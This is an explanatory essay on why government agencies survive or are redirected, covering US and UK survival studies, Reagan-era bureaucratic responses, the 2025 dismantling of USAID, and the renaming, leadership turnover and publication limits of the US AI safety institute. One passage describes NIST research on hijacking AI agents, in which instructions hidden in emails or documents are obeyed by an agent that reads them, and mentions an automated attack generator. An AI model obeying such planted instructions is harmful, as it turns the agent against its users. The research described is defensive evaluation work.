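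### What the curve implies for a body aged one or two

Both AI institutes were in their second year, counting from their announcements in late 2023, when ministers renamed them. In the year-by-year results, an agency in its second year has about twice the odds of termination of one that is more than twenty years old. If the older agency's risk were 3 percent a year, the younger one's would be about 6 percent. On these figures, most agencies still survive their second year.

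The political effects are larger. In the same estimates, moving from a friendly president under divided government to an unfriendly one under unified government multiplies the odds of termination by about 3.3. The American institute went through roughly this change in January 2025. It was not quite the most dangerous kind of turnover, because Republicans already controlled the House when the Biden administration announced the institute.

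Lewis left out research institutions and any office too small for the *Manual*, so the American institute probably wouldn't have qualified on either count. His data also cover only agencies created after 1945, the oldest of which had lasted just over fifty years by 1997, so they can't show whether an agency founded in 1905 is safer still.

A case from 1995 suggests that age can be a poor guide to whether a particular agency survives. Republicans had won control of Congress after promising to abolish three science agencies in the Interior Department. They eliminated the Bureau of Mines, which dated from 1910, along with its staff and most of its functions. The National Biological Service was only about two years old, but its work fared better. It lost its independence, but most of its people and work moved to the third agency, the Geological Survey, which had existed since 1879 and survived.

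### British ministers and their predecessors' agencies

Political turnover matters in Britain too, although it need not involve a change of party. In *The Politics of Agency Death*, James, Petrovsky and colleagues examined the survival of UK executive agencies, which carry out government services under their own chief executives, between 1989 and 2012. They found that ministers tried to make their mark by terminating agencies that earlier ministers had created. This tendency was stronger when an agency received heavy media attention.

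Agencies that missed their targets were no more likely to close than those that met them, and the agencies that replaced terminated ones performed no better. These results fit poorly with the learning model, in which politicians close agencies because they learn that the agencies are bad. The model could still be right if ministers care about public embarrassments that official targets don't capture, but then meeting every target would give a chief executive little security. Agencies that depended less on annual government funding were somewhat safer from closure.

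A British agency may face an unsympathetic minister very early, since a reshuffle can replace its founding minister within months. James and colleagues' findings suggest that strong performance would not help it much.

It can be hard to separate the effect of an agency's age from that of political turnover in a single round of closures, because age can indicate which party founded the agency. When the new coalition government announced closures of public bodies in 2010, Labour had governed since 1997 and the Conservatives for the eighteen years before that, so all bodies under 13 years old had been created under Labour and those aged 13 to 31 under the Conservatives. James and colleagues could separate the two effects more easily because they followed agencies for more than two decades, through several changes of minister.

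### Separating age from law, size and insulation

Old agencies often have other advantages, so an observer can easily credit their age with the effects of a statute. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis 2004) examines the features that make American agencies hard for a president to control. Some agencies have leaders with fixed terms, whom the president can't readily dismiss. Others must include members of both parties, or can send their budget requests to Congress without the approval of the Office of Management and Budget, which normally controls those requests on the president's behalf.

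The table gives his estimates for these features, except for the statute figure, which comes from his 2002 article. The fifty-year percentages are model estimates because few of the agencies had existed that long.

| Feature of the agency | Estimated difference in survival | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Congress created it by statute | About half the hazard rate of agencies created by executive action | A statute may also be a sign of wide support |
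| It has its own line in the federal budget | No clear difference | This is a crude measure of size |
| It can bypass normal White House budget review | About 60 percent survive fifty years, against 20 percent | Only 39 agencies had this power |
| Its leaders serve fixed terms | About 35 percent survive fifty years, against 25 percent | The result is only weakly significant |
| Its leadership must include both parties | More than twice as likely to survive fifty years | Only 23 agencies had this rule |
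| It regulates | About 48 percent survive fifty years, against 25 percent | This reflects the agency's work, not its design |

Being created by statute helps an agency survive because a president generally needs Congress to act to end it, while he can often end an agency that he or a predecessor created by order. Kaufman had found no difference in survival between the two kinds, but Lewis found a large one in both articles.

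A statute also protects an agency from its first day. Carpenter and Lewis estimate that a statutory agency in its second year has about 30 percent lower odds of termination than an agency over twenty years old created by executive order, assuming that a statute has the same effect at every age. A founder who wanted an agency to last would therefore do better to get a law passed than to rely on the agency surviving long enough to become established.

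The effect of size is harder to assess. The Wilson Quarterly reported that smaller agencies were more likely to vanish, but Lewis's measures of size had no clear effect in his main results. But an agency with a separate budget line doesn't necessarily have many staff, and a thousand employees spread across many congressional districts might protect an agency in ways his data don't capture.

Lewis argued that insulated agencies last because agencies beyond the president's reach produce policies closer to what Congress wants, so Congress has little reason to end them. He had to assume that their policies were closer, because no measure of policy existed for so many agencies. If he was right, these agencies survive largely by satisfying Congress, and they would be in trouble if both Congress and the president opposed them.

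None of these three American studies measures staff tenure or organizational culture. They account for an agency's age and legal form, but an old agency with a united staff looks the same in the data as an old one with a divided staff. Culture might partly explain why risk falls after the early peak, but so might a good record, loyal clients or the earlier closure of fragile agencies.

### When an agency counts as dead

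All of this evidence concerns termination, the most severe kind of redirection. Lewis started with the *Manual*'s list of terminated agencies. He counted an agency as terminated if the government had eliminated it with all its functions, or if its name, location and function had all changed, even though its staff and some of its work continued. He did not count an agency that had only changed its name or moved intact to another department.

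Lewis's data count some agencies as dead even though a new agency took over their work. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created the Surface Transportation Board to carry out the remaining functions. The creation of the Drug Enforcement Administration ended four earlier narcotics agencies, so the data show four deaths at a time when the government was expanding its work against drugs. Lewis included such cases because he wanted to know whether an agency's original design lasted, and he said that he was measuring the durability of structure, not function.

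Lewis's rule also misses major changes in agencies that it counts as survivors. If a new minister replaced an agency's director, stopped all its research and had the staff promote exports instead, the agency would still count as a survivor as long as she left its name and location alone. This would be true even if she replaced every employee over the following three years. Lewis acknowledged that the death rate might be higher if he had included agencies whose missions had changed fundamentally. Carpenter and Lewis likewise left out agencies that politicians had killed in practice by cutting their budgets. They thought such cases were rare and often ended in formal closure anyway.

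The two AI institutes would be hard to classify even if the data covered them. The American one has changed its name twice but stayed inside NIST, so it would count as surviving however much its work had changed. The British one changed its name and some of its functions in 2025, and moved to a different department in 2026. A strict coder could combine these changes and count it as terminated, while another could treat them as a renaming followed by a transfer and count it as surviving. Readers would learn little from either classification about what its researchers now do.

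Redirection may even be more common among agencies that are hard to terminate. A president who can't get Congress to abolish an agency can still appoint a new head, change its priorities or leave its vacancies unfilled. Carpenter and Lewis's model doesn't include these choices. Suppose a president dislikes 100 agencies, closes 4 and redirects 30 others. A study of termination would count 96 survivors, though he might have redirected the 30 because their statutes protected them from closure.

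Some agencies may also survive because they gave way. Lewis considered whether vulnerable agencies adjust their policies to keep Congress from ending them. He doubted that this would save them all, since they also have to please the president. But officials who drop an unpopular programme early can give opponents less reason to close their agency. If the agency survives, it looks the same in the data as one whose staff refused to change anything. Telling the two apart requires evidence of what each agency did before and after its opponents took power.

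## How established agencies fared under leaders who opposed their work

Ronald Reagan took office in 1981 promising to shrink the government, and he put critics of several agencies' work in charge of them. Scholars expected the staff to resist. *What Motivates Bureaucrats?* (Golden 2000) retells a story in which Franklin Roosevelt complained that changing anything in the Navy was "like punching a feather bed", because the bed returned to its old shape however hard he hit it.

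Reagan used a strategy that political scientists call the administrative presidency, which Richard Nixon had also tried. To change policy without asking Congress to change the law, the president fills posts at several levels of an agency with people who share his views. His budget office then cuts the agency's money and holds up its new rules. Golden studied Reagan because, if theories of bureaucratic resistance were right, career staff should have resisted him more than any other president.

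### What seven agencies produced

In *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, Wood and Waterman (1991) tracked the output of seven agencies in the late Carter and early Reagan years. They looked for changes after politicians used a particular tool, such as appointing a new head or cutting the budget.

Comparing the averages before and after an appointment can mislead, because an agency's inspections may have been falling for years or may drop every winter. Researchers therefore model the usual pattern first and then estimate how far output departs from it. The statisticians George Box and George Tiao published a standard way of doing this in 1975, which separates the size of a change from its speed. Suppose a new director changes monthly output by ω in the first month, and each month's further change is a fraction δ of the previous month's. After k months the total change is

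ω(1 + δ + δ² + … + δᵏ⁻¹)

which levels off at ω/(1 − δ).

Suppose a hypothetical agency carries out 100 inspections a month. If ω is −10 and δ is 0.5, inspections fall to 90 in the first month and 85 in the second, and settle at 80. If ω is −2 and δ is 0.9, they also settle at 80, but are still just above 90 after six months. Staff who deliberately delayed the change could produce the second pattern. A study that measured only the final level of inspections would miss the difference.

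Wood and Waterman found that all seven agencies responded to political tools. Appointments mattered more than budget changes, new laws, signals from Congress or reorganizations. These findings are hard to reconcile with the view that an agency returns to its earlier behavior whatever a president does.

This evidence covers what agencies produced, which is also what political leaders can most easily check. An inspector can make the required number of visits but look less carefully on each one. A change in output also doesn't show whether career staff obeyed a new director or people the director brought in did the work instead.

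Presidents don't always get the output they want from an agency. Between 1977 and 1985, the vigour of clean air enforcement at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at times moved in the opposite direction from what control by elected leaders would predict. The agency had considerable resources and staff eager to use them. But it was only about ten years old when Reagan took office, so its age probably doesn't explain the resistance.

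Lewis (2009), in *Revisiting the Administrative Presidency*, argues that presidents hand out many posts as patronage, and that filling an agency with political appointees can ultimately make it harder to control. One likely reason is that appointees who don't understand the work have to ask the career staff what is possible, so a president may gain more from appointing a capable director than a large number of loyal campaign workers.

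### Four agencies from the inside

Golden interviewed senior career staff at four agencies about how they had reacted to Reagan's appointees. She sorted the reactions into leaving, speaking up, cooperating loyally and cooperating without enthusiasm. Speaking up ranged from arguing in a meeting to leaking documents.

She expected more resistance at agencies with a history of success, a single dominant profession and a strong esprit de corps, the camaraderie and commitment that tie people to an agency. The table lists these features alongside what the staff did.

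| Agency and starting date | Experience before 1981 | Professions | Esprit de corps | Main reaction to Reagan's appointees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Rights Division, Justice Department, 1957 | Major victories in court | Lawyers | Strong | Argued, then complied, and many left |
| Food and Nutrition Service, 1969 | Policy changed with each administration | Nutritionists, psychologists and generalists | Weak | Complied |
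| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, 1970 | Courts and Congress overturned several rules | Engineers, lawyers, economists and psychologists | Weak | Complied |
| Environmental Protection Agency, 1970 | Fast growth and many chances of promotion | Scientists, engineers, lawyers and economists | Declining | Most complied, and a few leaked |

Officials usually complied with Reagan's appointees, even though the appointees wanted to reverse much of what these agencies had done. Sabotage was very rare. Most officials believed they should give their appointed superiors information and then carry out the decision. Many also feared for their careers. One reaction at the highway safety agency was, "You kept your mouth shut and your head low to keep your job."

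That agency had learned to be cautious. It had once required cars to have a device that kept the engine from starting until the driver fastened a seat belt, but the public was outraged and Congress vetoed the rule. Courts had also overturned or sent back several of its rules, including the first attempt to require air bags. By 1981 the staff had few successes to defend and mainly wanted to avoid another failure. The engineers among them also saw their job as presenting evidence for somebody else's decision.

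The Food and Nutrition Service, which runs federal food programmes, had changed direction so often that its staff had no settled view of the right policy. Many described themselves as liberal "do gooders", yet they went along with conservative appointees. Their cooperation did not fit the belief, which Nixon and Reagan both held when they took office, that liberal officials would sabotage them.

### Why the civil rights lawyers argued

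The Civil Rights Division comes closest to the old, cohesive agency described in the theory. Its lawyers had won important cases on voting rights and school desegregation, and they were proud of the precedents they had set. They spent months on the road together trying cases, mostly in the southern states, and saw each other socially in Washington. Arguing was also part of their job. Because they could find other legal work fairly easily, they risked less by quarreling with an appointee than a specialist in school lunches would have.

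The division's strong culture led its lawyers to challenge Reagan's appointees repeatedly, but they very rarely disobeyed them. Once they had lost an argument, they gave the courts the strongest case they could for positions they personally opposed. According to Golden, the division was more outspoken than the other agencies but no less responsive to the president.

The division was also the oldest of the four, but its age adds little to the explanation, because a young office of successful trial lawyers might have argued just as much. All four were about 24 years old or younger in 1981, so they can't show how an agency as old as the Forest Service would have behaved.

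The EPA's senior ranks became more compliant over its first ten years, contrary to the idea that age builds resistance. When the agency opened in 1970, it attracted committed environmentalists and ambitious officials from other agencies, much like the zealots and climbers in Downs's theory. Many of the environmentalists left because they found the agency too slow, and those who stayed rarely reached its top posts. The ambitious officials rose quickly and ran much of the agency by 1980. They cooperated with Reagan's appointees, while the environmentalists who remained in lower positions did most of the leaking. The agency had also outgrown the lunches and softball games that once held its staff together.

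Golden also lists newcomers who have not yet absorbed an agency's norms among those likely to resist. Socialization in the agencies she studied seems to have taught many recruits to defer to whoever was in charge, whereas it is usually thought to teach them to defend an agency's work.

Appointees' methods mattered more than any of these cultural differences. Appointees at the Civil Rights Division took cases away from career lawyers and argued them in court themselves. The administrator's office at the EPA drafted rules that career staff would previously have written, and the Food and Nutrition Service's appointees gave a major regulation to an outside consultant. Career staff could not reinterpret decisions they were excluded from, whatever norms they shared. Appointees at the highway safety agency kept returning proposed rules for more work. Demotions, transfers and, at the EPA, a list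 of officials to remove made open opposition look unwise.

Golden's account depends on what senior officials said about their own conduct, and an official who had sabotaged a policy had good reason not to admit it. Her focus on senior staff may also help explain why she found compliance at the EPA even though its clean air enforcement sometimes ran against the president's wishes. Managers can follow instructions while the people below them, who carry out inspections and prepare cases, continue to enforce the rules more vigorously than the president wants.

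### How the Trump administration dismantled USAID

Reagan's appointees bypassed many career staff but left most of them in the government. In 2025, Donald Trump's second administration removed staff on a much larger scale. The clearest case is the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran most American foreign aid.

President Kennedy established USAID by executive order in 1961, and Congress wrote it into law in 1998. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Agency for International Development* (2025), the agency had more than 10,000 staff, about two thirds of them overseas, and managed over $35 billion in 2024. It worked in about 130 countries. It was 63 years old, had outlasted eleven presidents and had a legal basis that the two AI safety institutes lacked.

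The dismantling of USAID began on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office, when he ordered a 90-day pause in foreign aid so that officials could review it. Ainsworth (2025) reports in *The fall of USAID* that within a month the agency's offices had closed, the pictures had been taken off the walls, and its senior leaders were at home.

In early February the Trump administration put more than 4,200 USAID employees on leave, according to Leadership Now Project's *USAID Shutdown*, as part of an effort led by its cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). Two unions sued. On 7 February Judge Carl Nichols stopped the agency from putting 2,200 employees on leave, and the aid news service Devex (2025) saw an internal email that reinstated them for a week. Nichols later declined to extend that protection with a preliminary injunction.

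A separate dispute over the frozen money shows how quickly the administration could cancel awards while the courts were still deciding whether it had to release the funds. On 25 February a judge gave it until the end of the next day to release funds it had frozen before 13 February. On the 26th the chief justice suspended that order, and the administration cancelled nearly 5,800 USAID awards. The Supreme Court lifted the suspension a week later and told the lower court to clarify what the government had to do. By then many of the projects had lost their awards, so releasing the old funds would not restart them.

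On 10 March the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced that the government had cancelled 83 percent of the agency's programmes and would move the rest to his department. Another judge, Theodore Chuang, then found that DOGE's closure of the agency had probably violated the Constitution. He ordered DOGE to restore employees' access and stop dismantling the agency, but an appeals court suspended his order on 28 March. The same day, employees received notices that most of their jobs would end by 1 July and the rest by 2 September.

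The administration also told Congress on 28 March that it would propose legislation to abolish USAID, according to Roots of Development's *USAID freeze timeline updated*. It sought this legal permission after cancelling most of the agency's work and giving the staff notice. On 1 July, Rubio announced that USAID had stopped delivering foreign aid.

### Which protections failed

The statute kept USAID in existence on paper, and in September 2025 other laws still gave it duties, including one on malnutrition that runs until October 2029. But a law can create an agency without specifying how many people it must employ or which projects it must fund. The 1998 law that gave USAID its legal basis also placed its head under the "direct authority and foreign policy guidance" of the secretary of state, who later wound the agency up.

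Congress controlled USAID's funding and could have defended the agency more firmly. In March 2025 it kept most foreign affairs accounts at the previous year's level. In July it took back $7.9 billion, most of which would have paid for programmes that USAID had run. Some members introduced bills to abolish the agency, while others introduced a bill to forbid spending money on abolishing it. Lewis's finding that agencies created by statute last longer depends largely on Congress's unwillingness to end them, and in 2025 Congress was divided and partly agreed with the president.

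The courts moved more slowly than the administration, and a contractor facing bankruptcy can't wait long for an appeal. A judge can order an agency to take people back, but they may return to a closed office with no projects to manage. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government froze, restarted, canceled and then reinstated some projects, and it left invoices unpaid on some that had resumed, despite court orders.

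USAID's culture seems to have had little chance to work as Wilson described, because the main instruction was to stop, and staff had few new orders to reinterpret. Their experience may well have helped the unions and their lawyers explain what was happening, and five former heads of the agency from both parties spoke out against the closure, but none of this required the administration to keep any staff working.

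### Staff losses at older agencies

The State Department, which dates from 1789 and absorbed USAID's remaining work, also lost staff. Elcano Royal Institute's *America adrift* puts the expected departures in 2025 at about 3,000 of the 18,000 staff based in Washington. The department fired 1,350 people in July, and about 1,600 more were thought to have taken voluntary retirement. The department chose whom to fire by office, regardless of performance or experience, so a diplomat with 25 years' service and a good record could be fired for being posted to an office that the administration no longer valued.

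The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the basic research at American universities, was founded in 1950. It lost roughly a third of its staff between the start of 2025 and April 2026. USAID gave notice to nearly all of its staff, while the State Department, the oldest of the three agencies, lost the smallest share. This pattern fits the argument that older agencies are more resistant, but the counts cover different periods and different groups of staff, and three agencies are too few to establish a trend. The administration's aims explain the order at least as well, since it wanted to end most foreign aid but keep conducting diplomacy.

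The Forest Service is the most interesting comparison because Kaufman made its culture famous. In February 2025 the Agriculture Department dismissed thousands of the Service's probationary employees, people in their first year or two in a post. The Service is 120 years old, but its new recruits have the same weak job protection as those at a new agency, as dismissals at NIST also showed. People with years in government can also be on probation if they have changed posts. In March the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, ordered the department to take its dismissed probationary workers back for 45 days.

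These dismissals probably did less immediate damage to the Service's culture than losing the same number of senior rangers would have, since the people who knew its habits best kept their jobs. More damage would appear later, because an agency that socializes recruits over many years can't replace several years of lost intake by promoting from within.

In July 2025 the agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, announced a plan to phase out the Service's nine regional offices. In Kaufman's account, those offices helped write directives and check on rangers. Without them, Washington would have fewer people to inspect the districts, but its orders would pass through one fewer level. The plan could therefore weaken the Service's control over its rangers or make them easier to direct, depending on who took over the offices' work.

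The president also ordered federal agencies to increase timber production. The Service's staff cooperated with a similar push under Reagan, but the Service now employs many more biologists and other specialists, who may be less willing to cooperate.

On 24 April 2026, Trump reportedly fired every member of the National Science Board, which helps set the NSF's policy and advises Congress and the president, according to the American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of April 27, 2026* (2026). The White House had not announced the decision, and the news came from members who had received dismissal emails. The board has existed since the 1950s and is required by statute. Its members are scientific experts who serve part-time for six years.

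A six-year term doesn't necessarily stop a president from dismissing a board member early, and the law didn't prevent the board from having no members for a time. The dismissals are weak evidence about the strength of the foundation's culture, since the members met occasionally and did not do its daily work. The earlier loss of a third of the foundation's staff probably mattered more to those who remained. AIP also listed a report in *Nature* that delays had left very few new grants being awarded, though the journal thought this might soon change.

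The table separates what happened to each body's people from what happened to its work and its legal status.

| Body | People | Tasks | Outputs | Legal existence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USAID | Almost everyone received notice | The State Department took over what remained | The government cancelled 83 percent of programmes | Still in statute in September 2025 |
| Forest Service | Thousands of probationary staff lost their jobs, at least temporarily | Greater emphasis on timber | Slow to show, since loggers often cut trees long after a sale | Unchanged |
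| National Science Board | All members reportedly lost their posts | No members left to set policy or give advice | The board had cancelled its April meeting before the dismissals | A statute still requires the board |

### Changing the work and removing the staff

Culture works through the people who stay in an agency and decide how to carry out orders. Suppose a minister tells 100 factory inspectors to inspect shops instead. If they think factories are more dangerous, they may be slow to learn the new rules and find reasons to keep visiting factories. After a year she might have half the shop inspections she wanted. If she only wants fewer factory inspections, she can dismiss 80 inspectors. The remaining 20 can't cover the factories that 100 did, even if they believe in the work as strongly as ever.

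A leader who wants an agency to do less needs much less cooperation from its staff than one who wants it to do something different. Reagan's appointees at the EPA still had to issue some rules and bring some cases, so they needed either the career staff or enough replacements. Rubio needed no replacement staff for most of the USAID programmes he cancelled.

Dismantling an agency causes problems for a leader who wants to keep part of its work. The State Department reportedly planned to take on 718 people to run the aid programmes it had inherited from USAID, about 7 percent of USAID's former workforce. USAID's inspector general warned Congress about losing specialized expertise and possibly data in the transfer. In April 2025 the administration admitted that some of its cuts had been mistakes. An agency's accumulated knowledge may give it some protection against a careful leader who can foresee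 these problems, but much less against one who discovers them afterwards or considers them acceptable.

Changing an agency's work can also drive out its staff. When a president centralizes decisions, the staff who care most about policy may put in less effort or leave. Reagan's appointees didn't have to dismiss most of the civil rights lawyers, because many found other jobs. Committed staff are also the most likely to maintain an agency's old norms, so bypassing them for a few years can have some of the same effect as dismissing them.

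An agency's culture may also survive the removal of its staff if they are rehired elsewhere. Former USAID employees could apply for the State Department's new aid posts, although in September 2025 it was unclear how many had got one. If they filled most of the posts, some of USAID's habits could survive in the department that was supposed to replace it, but little beyond its manuals would remain if the posts went to people who had never run an aid programme.

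### When courts and Congress brought work back

Officials recovered some of what they had lost in both periods. In the best-known case from the Reagan years, Raymond Peck, whom Reagan had put in charge of the highway safety agency, cancelled a rule requiring automatic protection, such as air bags, for people in cars. The Supreme Court struck down his decision in 1983. Golden thinks more input from career staff might have prevented the mistake. But it is hard to credit the agency's culture with the reversal, since by her account its staff were among the most cautious she studied. Outsiders brought the case, and the court enforced the rules on how agencies must justify such a decision.

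Staff played a larger part at the Civil Rights Division. Tim Cook, one of its lawyers, sent his resignation letter to the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*. Congress then held hearings on how the division was enforcing a 1980 law on the rights of people in institutions such as prisons and mental hospitals. Cook's professional convictions helped make the matter public, but the law gave Congress a standard for judging the division. Without it, Cook would have had a policy disagreement, and a committee would have had much less to investigate.

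Change at the EPA came from within the Reagan administration. Anne Gorsuch, Reagan's first administrator of the agency, left in 1983 during a conflict with Congress, and Reagan chose William Ruckelshaus to replace her. Ruckelshaus listened to career staff, who argued more openly than they had under Gorsuch but still complied with his decisions. Leaks from the agency's few whistle-blowers may have helped to discredit Gorsuch, but most senior staff disapproved of the whistle-blowers, so the leaks are weak evidence that a shared culture had defended the agency.

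Most of the restoration of agencies and staff in 2025 came through the courts. A judge temporarily blocked the administration from dismantling the Inter-American Foundation, a small aid agency, and the Merit Systems Protection Board gave Forest Service recruits a temporary reprieve. These decisions depended on constitutional questions, statutes and employment rules. Culture may play an indirect role, since a cohesive staff may be quicker to organize and pay for a lawsuit. But a judge has no reason to favor an agency because its employees have worked together for decades, and a two-year-old agency would have had much the same case under the same laws.

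## What happened to the US AI safety institute

The US AI Safety Institute had very little legal protection. As of July 2026, Congress had still not written its duties into law, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Donald Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI as one of his first acts after returning to office in January 2025. This did not abolish the institute, as Meyer (2025) noted in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, but it did remove the order whose duties the institute had been helping to carry out.

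The institute was also very small, with roughly 30 staff in August 2026 and less than $15 million a year in funding, according to Gold's CNN report *‘It feels like early COVID’*. Congress provided $10 million of that, and the rest came from a loan that a government technology fund was paying out over two years. Some of the best-known staff came from AI companies, which pay far more than the government does. Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety, had led work at OpenAI on alignment, or getting models to do what people intend.

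### Probation and the plan to cut NIST

Axios and Meyer both reported that most of the institute's staff were still on probation in February 2025, though neither gave a number. Probation at US agencies typically lasts a year. The institute had been announced about fifteen months earlier, so anyone who had joined after the first few months was still in their first year.

An agency that wanted to dismiss an established employee for poor work or misconduct generally had to give 30 days' notice, consider the employee's reply and be ready to defend its decision on appeal. It could usually dismiss a probationer with just a written notice giving the reason, and the grounds for appeal were narrow. A government that wanted to cut staff quickly therefore had good reason to start with probationers, whatever they worked on.

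On 19 February, Axios' *Scoop* cited unnamed sources in reporting that NIST, the institute's parent, was preparing to cut 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of the CHIPS programme, which subsidizes semiconductor manufacturing. Axios described the AI institute as "gutted". On 21 February, Frazier (2025) wrote in *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* that Trump had announced the plan. NIST had not confirmed it when Meyer asked on 20 February.

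The institute seems to have narrowly avoided major cuts, as Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported a few months later. Axios did not say how many of the institute's staff had lost their jobs. The figure of 497 is from a reported plan for the whole of NIST, and is not a count of people dismissed from NIST or from the institute, which had perhaps a few dozen staff.

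Axios left open whether the administration was targeting the institute for its work or because its staff were the easiest to fire. The other planned cuts suggest the second explanation. The administration said it wanted more chips made in America, yet the plan would have removed 57 percent of the CHIPS staff who handled incentives and 67 percent of those who worked on research. Congress had created the CHIPS program by statute in 2022 and given it more than $50 billion, but neither the statute nor the funding protected its new employees.

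NIST was founded in 1901 and had about 3,400 employees, so the 497 were about 15 percent of its workforce. At the institute, the share would have been more than half. This is the best evidence that the institute's youth put it at risk, but the risk came from its staff's short tenure, so an old agency that had just doubled in size would have been nearly as exposed.

The administration may have had political reasons as well. It left the institute's staff out of the AI summit in Paris that month, where Vice President JD Vance said the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". Elizabeth Kelly, the founding director, had announced her departure in early February. Frazier thought cuts at the institute were less surprising than cuts elsewhere at NIST, because Biden had built the institute to serve an approach to AI that Trump rejected.

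### A new name and a revised list of tasks

The incoming commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, did not seem hostile to the institute. At his confirmation hearing he praised NIST's scientists for understanding AI and said he wanted voluntary standards that the rest of the world would follow. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, was already planning a bill to rename the institute the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. The administration first considered a name that kept the word "safety", and an early draft of its press release left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged.

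In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described its main role as "more or less the same", while Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* described a sharp ideological break. The table compares the institute's earlier work with the tasks that the US Department of Commerce listed that month.

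| The institute's earlier work | Closest task in June 2025 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the most advanced models | Evaluate capabilities that may threaten national security, under voluntary agreements with companies | Narrower, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons |
| Help develop standards for testing models | Write guidelines on AI security and help industry develop voluntary standards | More emphasis on security |
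| Help develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content | None | Dropped from the list |
| Provide test environments for outside researchers | Support testing and joint research with industry | Vaguer, and centered on companies |
| Coordinate testing with other agencies | Coordinate testing with defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence bodies | Very little |
| Work with other countries | Represent US interests and oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation | Less about cooperation and more about competition |
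| None | Compare American and foreign systems and track international competition | New |
| None | Look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems | New |

FedScoop was right about the daily work, which still centered on evaluating models and writing guidelines. But adding competition with China to the agency's list of tasks and dropping content authentication did redirect it. Some of the dropped work continued elsewhere in NIST, where another laboratory kept evaluating ways to detect deepfakes.

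Wilson argues that staff resist tasks that clash with their existing work, and these additions mostly did not clash. Testing a Chinese model takes much the same skills as testing an American one. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, asked the center to study whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points and to publish the results as appropriate. The center had published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek by 30 September, about ten weeks later, which suggests that staff were not stalling.

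A presentation by NIST (2026) shows how the institute's research on hijacking AI agents was later used to compare Chinese and American models. In hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email or document, and an AI agent that reads them obeys. The institute published experiments on this in January 2025, for which its researchers had built a copy of an office software suite and filled it with thousands of realistic files. By March 2026 the center had also built a system that generates many attacks and keeps improving the ones that work, and was using it to show how much more vulnerable the Chinese models were. This let the researchers continue familiar work while giving the administration a comparison it wanted.

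### Burns, Fall and an acting director

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the center. Within days it replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

Accounts conflict on whether Burns had started work. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that he was still going through onboarding when the department picked Fall. An earlier version of the article said that Burns would leave the center. Transformer wrote that the White House removed him four days into the job. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, also said four days in a letter to Lutnick published in August (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Both accounts could be true if Burns had formally joined but was still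 completing the paperwork.

The explanations also differ. MeriTalk, citing the *Washington Post*, wrote that Burns had to leave once the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. A Commerce official said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. Whichever explanation is correct, the center's staff had no time to influence Burns and no power to keep him.

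Fall lasted three months. Axios' *Scoop* of 20 July 2026 reported his resignation, which the Commerce Department confirmed. A department official said the appointment was always meant to be temporary. In April, however, the department's spokesman had introduced Fall as "the next Director" and said nothing about a short term in the remarks Mitchell quoted. Khanna's letter says Fall resigned, but one of its questions to Lutnick cites public reporting that the White House had "abruptly ousted" him.

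Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became the center's acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the center still didn't have one in November.

### What the center could publish

On 5 May 2026 the center announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let it test their models before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change from the administration's earlier preference for rapid innovation without guardrails. A few days later the announcement disappeared from the center's website. Gold's sources said that the White House had asked for the announcement to be removed because it would conflict with an executive order Trump was about to sign. The center was also told to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of meetings with other agencies.

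Trump signed the order on 2 June. According to the *CAISI Letter* from Senator Budd's office (2026), it required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to create a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberspace. It also let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Some officials thought the order gave others work that the center already did.

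A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told the center to pause its public reports on models while they put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarizing that report, named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials. The instruction came amid worries that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A detailed account of how a model finds flaws in software could help attackers, which is a real argument for secrecy, but a weaker one for withholding a finding that a model censors political topics.

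Members of both parties objected. Republican senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible". Khanna complained in August that the center's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered censorship and propaganda, though Trump's own plan had called for evaluating both.

In November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* went further, reporting that the center had stopped publishing its research. NIST's publication list does not support this. It includes assessments of two models from the Chinese company Z.ai, released on 16 June and 14 August, and a joint assessment with the British institute that Khanna dates to July. A guide to handling incidents during training and testing is newer, since its title uses the term "super intelligence", which the government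 adopted at the end of September.

The center kept publishing after it was renamed in June 2025, but on a narrower range of subjects. All the assessments of named models on NIST's list since then concern Chinese systems. The institute published its joint reports with its British counterpart on American models before the renaming. The center may well have kept writing such reports for officials and the companies concerned, but outsiders can't check them.

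### The second renaming and the White House

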